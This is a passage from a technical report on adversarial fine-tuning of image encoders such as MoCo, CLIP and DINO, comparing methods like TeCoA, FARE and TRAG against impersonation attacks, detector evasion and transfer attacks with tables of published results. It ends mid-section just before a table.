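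Petrov and Kwiatkowska expect a better balance between attacked and unattacked pictures to reduce this drawback. They also suggest separate batch normalisation for the two kinds, so that the network doesn't rescale its internal values using averages over both.

MoCo v3 replaces the convolutional network of MoCo v2 with a transformer. For this encoder, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used the attacked pictures in both roles in the loss, matching each one to its unattacked partner and the partner to it. They again trained for 10 epochs, with a learning rate ten times the original. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 3.3 points, and with the detail removed, the targeted version did slightly better than the original encoder.

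The fine-tuned MoCo v3 encoders lost less accuracy, but they also gained less resistance on most measures, and cat and dog impersonations succeeded against them more often than before fine-tuning. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the learning rate was still too low. If so, accuracy held up partly because the training had changed the encoders so little.

### TeCoA: training against text labels

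CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which map pictures and sentences into the same space. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with the embedding of a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the most similar sentence gives the class. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the classes need not have appeared in training.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, hardens this classifier. Let tₖ be the sentence for class k and let

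fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

be its cosine similarity to the picture. For a picture x of class y, the loss is

L_TeCoA = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of −log [ exp(f_y(x + δ)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x + δ)) ].

The inner attack lowers the correct sentence's score relative to the others, and the update raises it again. Only the image encoder changes. According to the appendix of *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA used two attack steps, a budget of 1/255 and ten epochs. The paper's own tests of TeCoA used ten steps and two epochs, because Schlarmann and colleagues had got better results with those settings.

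Schlarmann and colleagues found two weaknesses in the loss. It uses only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so training can change a picture's similarity to any other sentence. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change the length too. The second weakness matters for vision-language models because many of them use embeddings without normalizing their length.

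### FARE: holding embeddings in place

Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and uses the loss

L_FARE = max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²,

which is the squared Euclidean distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked picture and the old encoder's embedding of the clean one. The inner attack is an untargeted attack, with the starting point fixed by the old encoder. Because δ = 0 is among the permitted perturbations, a small loss also keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to their old values. Programs built on the original encoder can then switch to the new one without retraining. The contrastive loss for MoCo has no such term, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a new linear probe for each of their encoders.

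Schlarmann and colleagues proved that holding an image's embedding in place also preserves its similarity to every sentence, including those outside the training set. If the embedding moves by a distance s, its cosine similarity to any text embedding changes by at most 2s divided by its old or new length, whichever is greater. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the change is at most 0.1.

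The two methods affect accuracy on clean images differently. With a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, because it trained on ImageNet's labels, but lowered average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%. FARE left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged at 74.2% and lowered the average on the other datasets to 67.0%.

FARE also works for image encoders that have no paired text encoder. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to DINO and DINOv2, the predecessors of DINOv3, with a budget of 4/255. They could not use TeCoA, which needs a text encoder to supply the class embeddings.

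### What the training constrains

Suppose fine-tuning has succeeded to the point where no perturbation within the budget ε moves any picture's embedding by more than r. Take two pictures, x and t, whose embeddings are a distance D apart. If an attacker could alter both within the budget and make their embeddings meet at a point p, then the route from f(x) to p and on to f(t) would have length at most r + r. The direct distance cannot exceed the length of that route, so

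D = ‖f(x) − f(t)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − p‖ + ‖p − f(t)‖ ≤ 2r.

If no allowed perturbation can move an embedding by more than r, an attacker who alters two pictures cannot make their embeddings match when they start more than 2r apart. For embeddings that start 10 apart, r = 3 leaves a distance of at least 4. With r = 6, the bound does not rule out a match, although the attacker may still fail.

The same condition, D > 2r, also rules out the overlap that Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure. After both pictures are altered, the impostor's embedding is at least D − r from the first picture's original embedding, and the altered first picture's embedding is at most r from it. When D > 2r, D − r is greater than r, so the impostor is always farther away.

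In the private-classifier threat model, the attacker alters only the source. The source's embedding therefore remains at least D − r from the target's, so D > r prevents an exact match, but an attack can still fool the classifier without one.

FARE comes closest to training for this condition directly. If its loss is at most r² for both pictures, each attacked embedding lies within r of that picture's embedding under the original encoder. The attacked embeddings therefore cannot coincide if the original encoder placed the pictures more than 2r apart. TeCoA penalises attacks that make a picture of a cat resemble the sentence for a dog, but it doesn't directly limit attacks that move one dog's embedding onto that of another dog of the same breed. It would therefore be less useful for identifying individual animals than for sorting them by breed. MoCo's contrastive loss doesn't fix a radius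 either, since it only favours making an attacked picture more similar to its own partner than to the pictures in the queue.

Limiting how far an attack can move embeddings doesn't necessarily protect a classifier that the attacker has access to. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* tested DINO after fine-tuning with DeACL, a method whose loss has separate terms for keeping clean embeddings near their old directions and attacked embeddings near the clean ones. Under an attack that pushed embeddings as far as possible, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 had 73% accuracy with the fine-tuned encoder and 1% with ordinary DINO. Under an attack that used the classifier's own gradients, accuracy with the fine-tuned encoder was 2%. An attacker who knows the classifier's boundary can find a direction in which a short move crosses it.

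### Why the constraint is only approximate

Training does not give a single r that holds for every picture, partly because the inner attack may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their many restarts of PGD do not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. Attacks during training are also short, with two steps in the original TeCoA and ten in FARE, so an attacker who runs more steps can search more thoroughly than the trainer did.

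The outer problem then averages over pictures. Suppose an attack moves 99 embeddings by 1 and one by 10. The mean squared movement is about 2, which suggests a typical movement of 1.4, but one embedding has moved about seven times that far. An attacker who can choose the source picture can look for such cases.

The average also covers only the training pictures. The DeACL experiment fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet. STL10, whose pictures come from ImageNet, was the only dataset where the encoder clearly gained some resistance to the classifier-based attack. Accuracy on STL10 under this attack rose from 0% to 23%. The paper attributes the poor results on other datasets to the mismatch between training and test data.

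Adversarial fine-tuning does not directly limit the effect of perturbations larger than those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked classification on the 13 datasets with perturbations of up to 2/255 and 4/255. The encoder trained with FARE at 2/255 kept an average accuracy of 43.1% under attacks at 2/255, but only 20.5% at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised accuracy under attacks at 4/255 to 32.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 67.0% to 61.1%.

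Even an ideal limit r, one that held around every possible picture, including altered ones, would weaken quickly beyond its budget. An attacker with k times the budget ε could take k steps of size ε and move the embedding by up to k × r. A perturbation of 0.05, the smaller budget in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests, takes four steps of at most 4/255. An encoder with an ideal limit at 4/255 would then be guaranteed to separate only pictures more than 8r apart. At 0.10, the pictures would have to be more than 14r apart. Real training enforces the limit only around unaltered photographs, so even these weaker guarantees don't follow.

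*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a lower limit on the cosine similarity between a picture's clean and attacked embeddings by running the encoder on 10,000 randomly noised copies of the picture. Its main threshold is a similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. The argument about distances also applies to angles, so an attacker who alters one picture cannot exactly match a target more than 60 degrees away. If the attacker can alter both pictures, the guarantee covers only pairs more than 120 degrees apart, which excludes any two pictures whose embeddings are even slightly similar.

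### How newer methods change the recipe

Most variants of adversarial fine-tuning from 2025 and 2026 are for CLIP, and their main tests measure whether it still assigns the right label under attack. These tests are weak evidence about whether one picture can be made to impersonate another, but the new losses change which movements of the embedding the training discourages.

Several methods replace TeCoA's stock sentence with richer text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* uses detailed captions of the training pictures. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether attacks on "A photo of a dog" and similar sentences also work against fuller descriptions. All the attacked pictures became less similar to the stock sentence, but only 65% became less similar to descriptions written by a language model. Fine-tuning with an inner attack on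 one phrasing therefore prepares the encoder poorly for attacks on others. The paper's method, SAFT, instead attacks a picture's average similarity to the five descriptions of its class that are closest in meaning to the class name.

SAFT kept 35.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, averaged over 15 datasets outside the training data. The best earlier method in the comparison kept 31.5%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks, SAFT's lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2 (30.1% against 28.9%).

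Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tune CLIP on a million web pictures with captions instead of class labels. They use the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training and attack all the pictures in a batch jointly to raise that loss. This is similar to Petrov and Kwiatkowska's attack on MoCo's contrastive loss, except that each picture is paired with a caption. Web captions are noisy and can distort the embeddings, so another version adds penalties for drift. Penalizing drift in the embeddings mainly preserved accuracy on clean pictures, while penalizing drift in their similarities to the captions mainly improved resistance to attack.

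*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) examines the direction of the drift. FARE penalises movement equally in all directions, although some matter much more than others for comparing pictures with text. *AGFT* (2026) instead trains the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities for a set of sentences, which protects the directions that separate those sentences but not the others. Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, makes small changes to the text encoder's input, measures which way the text embedding moves, and penalises drift most heavily in the directions where that embedding moves most.

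The table gives the encoders' average accuracy over 16 datasets, on clean pictures and under attack. The attack uses the same perturbation budget as the training. All the encoders started from the same small version of CLIP, which scores 65.6% on clean pictures before fine-tuning.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 42.9% / 18.9% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
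| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 52.5% / 22.8% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
| AGFT | 60.9% / 43.2% | 56.4% / 33.6% | 52.5% / 26.6% | 49.0% / 21.4% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 56.4% / 28.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

Every method loses accuracy on clean pictures as the budget grows, and TRAG loses the least. However, TRAG allows more drift in the directions that matter little for text than a uniform penalty of the same total weight would. A program that compares pictures with each other may rely on those directions, so TRAG's advantage may not carry over to impersonation between pictures.

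*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) hardens CLIP's text encoder instead. Its method, LEAF, uses FARE's loss with sentences in place of pictures, and limits the attack to a set number of character edits, usually one. Since letters have no gradient to follow, the attack used in training tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. LEAF raised accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. Trainers can harden the two encoders separately, because each has its own frozen reference. Hardening the text encoder doesn't protect against an attack that matches one picture to another, because that attack uses only the image encoder.

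Changing one letter can turn a word into a different word, as with "cat" and "car", and LEAF's loss then trains the text encoder to give two different meanings the same embedding. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed such edits, training the text encoder lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%. They avoided most of this drop by forbidding edits that create new English words. Image fine-tuning has no equivalent rule and relies on a small perturbation budget to keep the picture's meaning the same. If the budget were large enough for the inner attack to draw part of a dog on a cat, the training would penalise the encoder for reflecting the change in its embedding.

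## Which impersonation attacks succeed before and after fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an embedding harder to move, but an impersonation attack only has to move it far enough to change a downstream program's answer. In October 2022, Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured both how far attacks moved embeddings and how often impersonations succeeded. Fine-tuning greatly improved most of the distance scores, but it lowered the success rate of long impersonation attacks only slightly, and raised that rate for one encoder. Researchers have since had much better results with CLIP and DINO, although mostly at smaller perturbation budgets.

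### Impersonation rates for cats and dogs

The table shows the share of altered cat and dog images that a linear probe classified as the other animal after 3, 10 and 50 attack steps.

| Encoder | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, original | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 18.9% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 15.7% | 56.3% | 71.8% |
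| MoCo v2, fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 15.2% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| MoCo v3, original | 21.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on targeted attacks | 38.3% | 77.5% | 95.6% |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on untargeted attacks | 29.7% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned on contrastive-loss attacks | 22.7% | 76.0% | 95.4% |

For MoCo v2, fine-tuning roughly halved the success rate of three-step attacks. With ten steps, attacks on the fine-tuned versions succeeded only 3 to 8 percentage points less often than attacks on the original, and with 50 steps the difference was at most 5 points. Fine-tuning on targeted attacks gave the least protection, even though they are the closest match to the attacks used in the test. With 30 steps, attacks on that version succeeded slightly more often than attacks on the original (75.1% against 74.4%).

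The paper's abstract reports a twofold decrease in the attack's success rate, but the tables show this decrease only for the three-step attack. The paper's discussion of the results attributes it to the five-step attack instead.

The rates also suggest, roughly, that fine-tuning adds little work for an attacker. Three-step attacks fooled the probe 34.2% of the time with the original MoCo v2. If the rates rise in a straight line between the measured points, an attacker needs about six steps to do as well against any of the fine-tuned versions, and the three added steps take almost no extra computation.

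However, an attack with fewer steps may also change the image less. If each step was 0.01, as in the altered pictures that Petrov and Kwiatkowska show, three steps could shift a pixel value by at most 0.03 after the random start, and ten steps by at most 0.10. The fine-tuned encoders may therefore resist small perturbations however long the attacker searches, or they may just take a few more steps to fool. These rates can't distinguish the two explanations, because attacks with more steps could also make larger changes.

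### The reversal for MoCo v3

Fine-tuning made MoCo v3 easier to fool at every attack length. For 50-step attacks, the failure rate fell from 9.8% to about 4.5%.

The original MoCo v3's rates after 3 and 10 steps, 21.0% and 52.4%, match those listed for SimSiam, an unrelated encoder, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The reversal doesn't depend on these two numbers, because the rate also rose with fine-tuning for attacks of 30 steps (from 82.7% to about 93%) and 50 steps, where the two encoders' figures differ.

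Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that a low learning rate is the cause. That would explain why fine-tuning helped only a little, but it does not explain well why fine-tuning made an encoder easier to fool, since attacks on a barely changed encoder should succeed about as often as before. They also leave open whether transformers respond differently from convolutional networks. Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because Croce and colleagues later made several transformers much harder to fool by fine-tuning them with a different method, FARE.

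MoCo v3's breakaway risk also rose after fine-tuning, from 0.230% to between 0.285% and 0.406%. The untargeted attacks moved embeddings no farther from their originals than before, so the embeddings probably landed in more crowded parts of the space. Fine-tuning may have made it easier to move an embedding towards those of other pictures, which would make impersonation easier too. This explanation is a guess, and the published scores are not detailed enough to test it.

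### Distance scores tell a different story

The next table compares the impersonation rates with the distance-based scores. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured the distances on PASS, a collection of photographs without people. The ranges cover the three fine-tuned versions of each encoder, and the remaining distances are for the smaller budget, 0.05.

| Score | MoCo v2 | MoCo v2, fine-tuned | MoCo v3 | MoCo v3, fine-tuned |
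|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance left after 10 steps | 52.1% | 87.4–91.6% | 63.2% | 77.3–82.3% |
| Distance left after 50 steps | 20.5% | 62.8–71.6% | 20.3% | 26.2–31.3% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 4.4–9.6% |
| Median adversarial margin | −16.5% | 61.5–76.0% | −3.4% | 18.0–26.6% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000–0.049% | 0.230% | 0.285–0.406% |
| Original still the nearest neighbour | 0% | 17.0–64.4% | 0% | 0% |
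| Impersonation rate after 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.8–76.2% | 90.2% | 95.4–95.6% |

The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 are far more robust than the original when measured by distance. A 50-step attack left at least three times as much of the distance to the target, and overlap disappeared. Untargeted attacks also became weaker. Against the original, 50 steps typically moved an embedding farther than the distance between 99.9% of random pairs of photographs. Against the version fine-tuned on the contrastive loss, that figure fell to 3.4%, or 18.4% under the larger budget. However, the probe still confused cats and dogs almost as often as before fine-tuning.

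The ordinary encoders show a similar mismatch. All seven in the next table use the same convolutional architecture. ResNet50 comes from a classifier trained with labels, and the others learned without labels by different methods.

| Encoder | Distance left after 50 steps | Rate, 3 steps | Rate, 10 steps | Rate, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 44.3% | 23.2% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| PixPro | 37.6% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 86.7% |
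| SimCLR v2 | 36.4% | 40.0% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 28.1% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 80.6% |
| ResNet50 | 27.4% | 41.5% | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 22.2% | 48.7% | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 20.5% | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |

After 50 steps, AMDIM had the most distance left but was the easiest encoder to fool, while MoCo v2 had the least and was the hardest. Across all seven encoders, the rank correlation between the distance left and the impersonation rate is about 0.7, so encoders that kept more distance tended to be fooled more often. Seven encoders are too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support using the remaining distance as a proxy for resistance to impersonation.

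The ranking also depends on the number of attack steps. Attacks on AMDIM had the second-lowest success rate after 3 steps. Among ordinary encoders, MAE, a transformer, had the lowest rate after 3 steps (12.5%) and 10 steps (43.2%), and Petrov and Kwiatkowska call it the most robust to impersonation. After 50 steps, however, MAE's rate was 83.9%, higher than SimSiam's or MoCo v2's.

### Why the two can come apart

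A linear probe uses only a few directions in the embedding space to tell cats from dogs, whereas the Euclidean distance counts every direction. Suppose the embeddings of a cat and a dog differ by 2 in the direction the probe uses and by 9.8 at right angles to it, so they are about 10 apart. If the probe's boundary is halfway between them, moving the cat's embedding 1.1 towards the dog's in the probe's direction changes the label. The remaining distance is √(0.9² + 9.8²) ≈ 9.84, or 98% of what it was. An attack that minimises the whole distance can therefore cross the boundary long before it gets close to the target.

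This explains how a mismatch can arise but not why it was greatest for AMDIM. There are several other possible reasons.

The distances come from random pairs of photographs, while the impersonation rates come from pairs of a cat and a dog. All the encoders were tested on the same two datasets, so this difference matters only if some encoders place cats and dogs unusually close together compared with random pictures. AMDIM may do this, but the published tables don't include distances for the cats and dogs.

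The step sizes probably differ too, since the steps in the distance measurements were apparently ten times shorter. Many of the distances were still falling when the shorter-step attack ended. Between 30 and 50 steps, the remaining distance fell from 44.1% to 28.1% for SimSiam and from 72.4% to 62.8% for the targeted version of MoCo v2. A longer attack could change both the scores and the ranking. The difference in step size is probably a large part of why the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 look so good on distance and so poor on impersonation.

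Much of AMDIM's apparent advantage comes from using Euclidean distance. Measured by the largest gap in any single number of the embedding, only 24.2% of its distance remained, almost the same as for ResNet50 (24.5%). By cosine similarity, however, AMDIM's altered images are still farther from their targets than those of any other encoder in the table.

Differences in probe accuracy don't explain the pattern. ResNet50's probe was the most accurate on ImageNet (74.1%) and PixPro's was among the least accurate (58.0%), but the attacks fooled both nearly 90% of the time.

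Measuring the distances on the same cats and dogs, with the same steps, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the test conditions. Until that is done, any claim that an encoder resists impersonation needs to be supported by an impersonation rate.

### What the certificates cover

Gradient attacks can miss perturbations that would work, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska also computed guarantees with randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer's share is large enough, the method guarantees that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length, calculated over all pixel values, can change it. They tested 200 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 noisy copies of each.

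Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. At a radius of 0.935, it was three times as high for the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 as for the original. The guarantee covers every perturbation of that length, including impersonation attacks. It has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

The radius is small compared with the budgets of the attacks above. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by the same amount produces a perturbation with a length of 388 times that amount. A radius of 0.935 therefore covers uniform changes of up to 0.0024 per value, or about 0.6 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. The smaller impersonation budget, 0.05, is about 20 times this per-value change.

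The factor of three also comes from the extreme end of what the test could certify. At the noise level used, certifying a radius of 0.935 requires about 99.99% of the noisy copies to be classified correctly, and even 100,000 correct out of 100,000 would certify only about 0.95. Each of the 200 pictures counts for half a percentage point, so the ratio may depend on just a few of them. The guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier with its own probe, which was trained on noisy pictures, and does not cover the plain probe from the cat and dog test.

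A better certified score does not always mean a lower impersonation rate. Petrov and Kwiatkowska summarise each encoder by its average certified radius, given as a percentage. Fine-tuning raised it from 56.3% to between 73.0% and 77.5% for MoCo v2, and from 13.2% to between 30.6% and 38.5% for MoCo v3, even though MoCo v3 became easier to fool. Among the ordinary encoders, AMDIM had the best score (68.3%) but also the highest impersonation rate after 50 steps. The certificates cover only small perturbations, however, and AMDIM did well against three-step attacks, so the conflict is smaller than it seems.

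### Hiding unsafe images from a search

In 2025, Croce and colleagues tested fine-tuned encoders on detecting pornographic images, a task where someone has an obvious reason to attack. Their detector gives each image the label of whichever of 1,500 labelled images has the most similar embedding, without using a trained classifier. The labelled images are divided equally into safe, unsafe and in-between classes.

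The attacker has the encoder but not the labelled collection. They take 16 other pictures of the class they want to imitate and perturb the image to reduce the average distance between its embedding and those of the 16 pictures, so the impersonation attack has several targets at once. The attack used APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and ran for 200 steps with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

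| Encoder or similarity measure | Unsafe images detected, unaltered | Unsafe images detected, attacked | Attacked unsafe images labelled safe | Attacked safe images labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| DINO fine-tuned with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 26.9% | 36.7% |
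| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% | 41.2% | 55.0% |

The last three rows are earlier measures of how similar two images look. DreamSim combines three encoders and does best on unaltered images, while LipSim and R-LPIPS were designed to resist attack. None of the three detected more than 36% of the attacked unsafe images. CLIP fine-tuned with FARE detected 75% and did as well as ordinary CLIP on unaltered images.

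The average of the last two columns is comparable to the cat and dog impersonation rate. Under a long attack, fine-tuning lowered this average from 89% to 26% for CLIP and from 80% to 32% for DINO, a much larger benefit than MoCo v2 got after 50 steps.

The difference could have several causes. The budget was 0.031 instead of 0.05 or 0.10, and FARE constrains embeddings more directly than MoCo's contrastive loss. The classes also differed. In a similar test, Croce and colleagues tried to pass off pictures of guns as harmless animals and objects. The detector still recognised 92.4% of the attacked guns with fine-tuned CLIP, compared with 9.9% with ordinary CLIP. Guns and koalas have less in common than cats and dogs, so an attacker probably has to move the embedding farther. Measuring how much each condition contributed would require a test that changes one at a time.

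Croce and colleagues also attacked a detector used by LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of web images for training AI. LAION filters these images with a small classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings. When the attacker knew the encoder but not the classifier, the share of unsafe images that the detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. When the attacker knew both, it fell to zero. The nearest-neighbour detector with fine-tuned CLIP caught 82.8% when the attacker knew only the encoder, with the in-between class removed.

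Rejecting an image when either detector flags it raised this to 91.0%. The attacks behind this figure targeted each detector separately, which favours the attacker, because a real attacker would have to fool both with a single image. The combined system also raises more false alarms. It accepted 89.6% of unaltered safe images, compared with 98.2% for LAION's detector alone, and only 9.3% of safe images that an attacker had altered to look unsafe.

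### Judging which of two pictures is more similar

Another of their tests compares the encoder's choice with people's on which of two pictures is more like a third, a task psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). The attacker alters the third picture to reverse the encoder's choice and, unlike in the retrieval test, has everything needed to compute the answer. The table gives results for NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

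| Encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 per pixel value | Euclidean length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO fine-tuned with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Here, fine-tuning also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that carry little meaning, so the remaining ones fit human judgement better. On ordinary classification, however, the fine-tuned encoders lost accuracy.

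TeCoA did better than FARE on NIGHTS but worse at detecting unsafe images. With CLIP's convolutional version, TeCoA detected 79.0% of unaltered unsafe images, while FARE detected 92.2%. With one transformer version, TeCoA detected only 32.2%. This is consistent with its weaker classification outside ImageNet.

The last column of the table shows results for a kind of attack not used in fine-tuning. The attacks used in fine-tuning had a limit on the change to each pixel value. This one has a limit on the total Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can change a few values a lot if the rest stay nearly the same. Most of the resistance carried over on NIGHTS, but less did on BAPPS, a set of small image patches with distortions such as blur. On BAPPS, CLIP fine-tuned with FARE made the same choice as people 74.0% of the time without an attack, 19.0% under the kind of attack used in fine-tuning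 and 6.0% under the new kind. Random guessing would get 50%, so an attacker could still reverse most choices.

### Longer attacks and larger budgets

Impersonations of cats and dogs succeeded more often the longer the attack ran, so Croce and colleagues might have stopped their attack on fine-tuned CLIP too early. When they increased it from 50 steps to 1,000, accuracy on NIGHTS stayed at 74.3% with the budget of 4/255 and fell from 66.7% to 65.6% with the limit on Euclidean length. They also tried Square Attack, which changes random squares of the picture and uses no gradients. After 5,000 attempts per picture, it had found no successful perturbation that APGD had missed.

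These checks make it unlikely that the resistance comes from a poor search. They also show that fine-tuning can do more than slow an attacker down, at least within a small budget.

The resistance fails at large enough budgets, where accuracy on NIGHTS fell to zero. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that their attack worked properly. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's larger budget is 25.5/255, more than three times the largest in the retrieval tests, so we can't infer from the 75% detection rate what would happen at that budget.

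DINO's weakness to attacks on the task itself extends beyond classification. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) used DINO to label every pixel of street scenes and scored how well the labelled regions matched the true ones, from 0 to 1. A version of DINO fine-tuned with DeACL scored 0.36 on unaltered pictures, 0.31 under an attack on the embeddings, and 0.03 under an attack that used the gradients of the labelling task itself. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. When the task was estimating the distance of objects from the camera, fine-tuning also helped against the attack on the embeddings but hardly helped against the attack on the task.

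### Ordinary encoders in 2026

Most vision-language models still use encoders without adversarial fine-tuning. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target picture, then altered it over 50 steps to match the target's embedding, using only the image encoder. The full model then described the altered picture in a sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the description fitted the target.

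| Model | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These rates are far below the 76% to 91% for cats and dogs with ordinary convolutional encoders, although the two smaller budgets are the same. The task was harder because the attack had to make the model describe a particular, usually unrelated, scene, whereas a cat picture only had to land on the dog side of a boundary. Untargeted attacks, which could change the description to anything else, succeeded at least 93% of the time against every model.

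Zini and colleagues regard Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks, but the low success rate against it may partly reflect a weak attack. Doubling the perturbation budget from 0.10 to 0.20 did not raise that rate, and slightly lowered the rate for Granite-Vision. The number or size of the steps probably limited the attack instead, as in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's distance measurements. It is also unclear which kind of step Zini and colleagues used, because their text describes the usual sign step but their pseudocode multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, which can produce very small changes. A longer attack on Phi-3.5-Vision would show whether its encoder is unusual.

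### Fine-tuned encoders as a source of attacks

The attacks so far assume that the attacker has the victim's encoder. If the victim keeps it private, the attacker can compute the perturbation on another encoder and hope that it transfers. When Sabour and colleagues tried this in 2016, other networks often misclassified the altered pictures, but rarely as the class the attacker wanted. Networks with some adversarial training are much better for computing perturbations that transfer.

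Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, computed attacks on versions of ResNet50 that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their training. They first used these attacks, with a budget of 16/255, to try to make other networks assign a chosen class. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet50 succeeded 3.9% of the time against ViT, a standard transformer classifier, and 0.4% against CLIP. Attacks from a ResNet50 trained on perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1 succeeded 36.0% of the time against ViT and 26.7% against CLIP. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by only two-thirds of a level.

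They then carried out an impersonation attack, as this report defines it, by altering 990 pictures to match the ResNet50 embeddings of ten others. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each altered picture and its target in a different network.

| Network that receives the attack | Ordinary ResNet50 | Trained at length 0.1 | Trained at length 1 | Trained at length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
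| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Slight adversarial training raises the similarities in every row of the table, but a lot of it lowers them again. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between CLIP and ViT, because the table has no values for unaltered pictures. CLIP's higher figures therefore don't mean that the attack worked better on it than on ViT.

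Springer and colleagues attribute this to the features that networks share. An ordinary network uses many fragile patterns, some of which other networks may not use. A perturbation can match the target by changing those patterns and have little effect on other networks. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile patterns, so the attacker has to change features that other networks also use. With stronger training, the network stops using even some patterns that ordinary networks depend on, so the attack no longer changes them.

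The best source network for an attack therefore depends on the target network. When the target had undergone strong adversarial training, attacks from ordinary networks failed, and success rose with the robustness of the source network.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern with untargeted attacks on classifiers. They trained 36 architectures adversarially at a budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. To test transfer, they computed attacks on eight small networks at 16/255 and applied them to 16 larger ones. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

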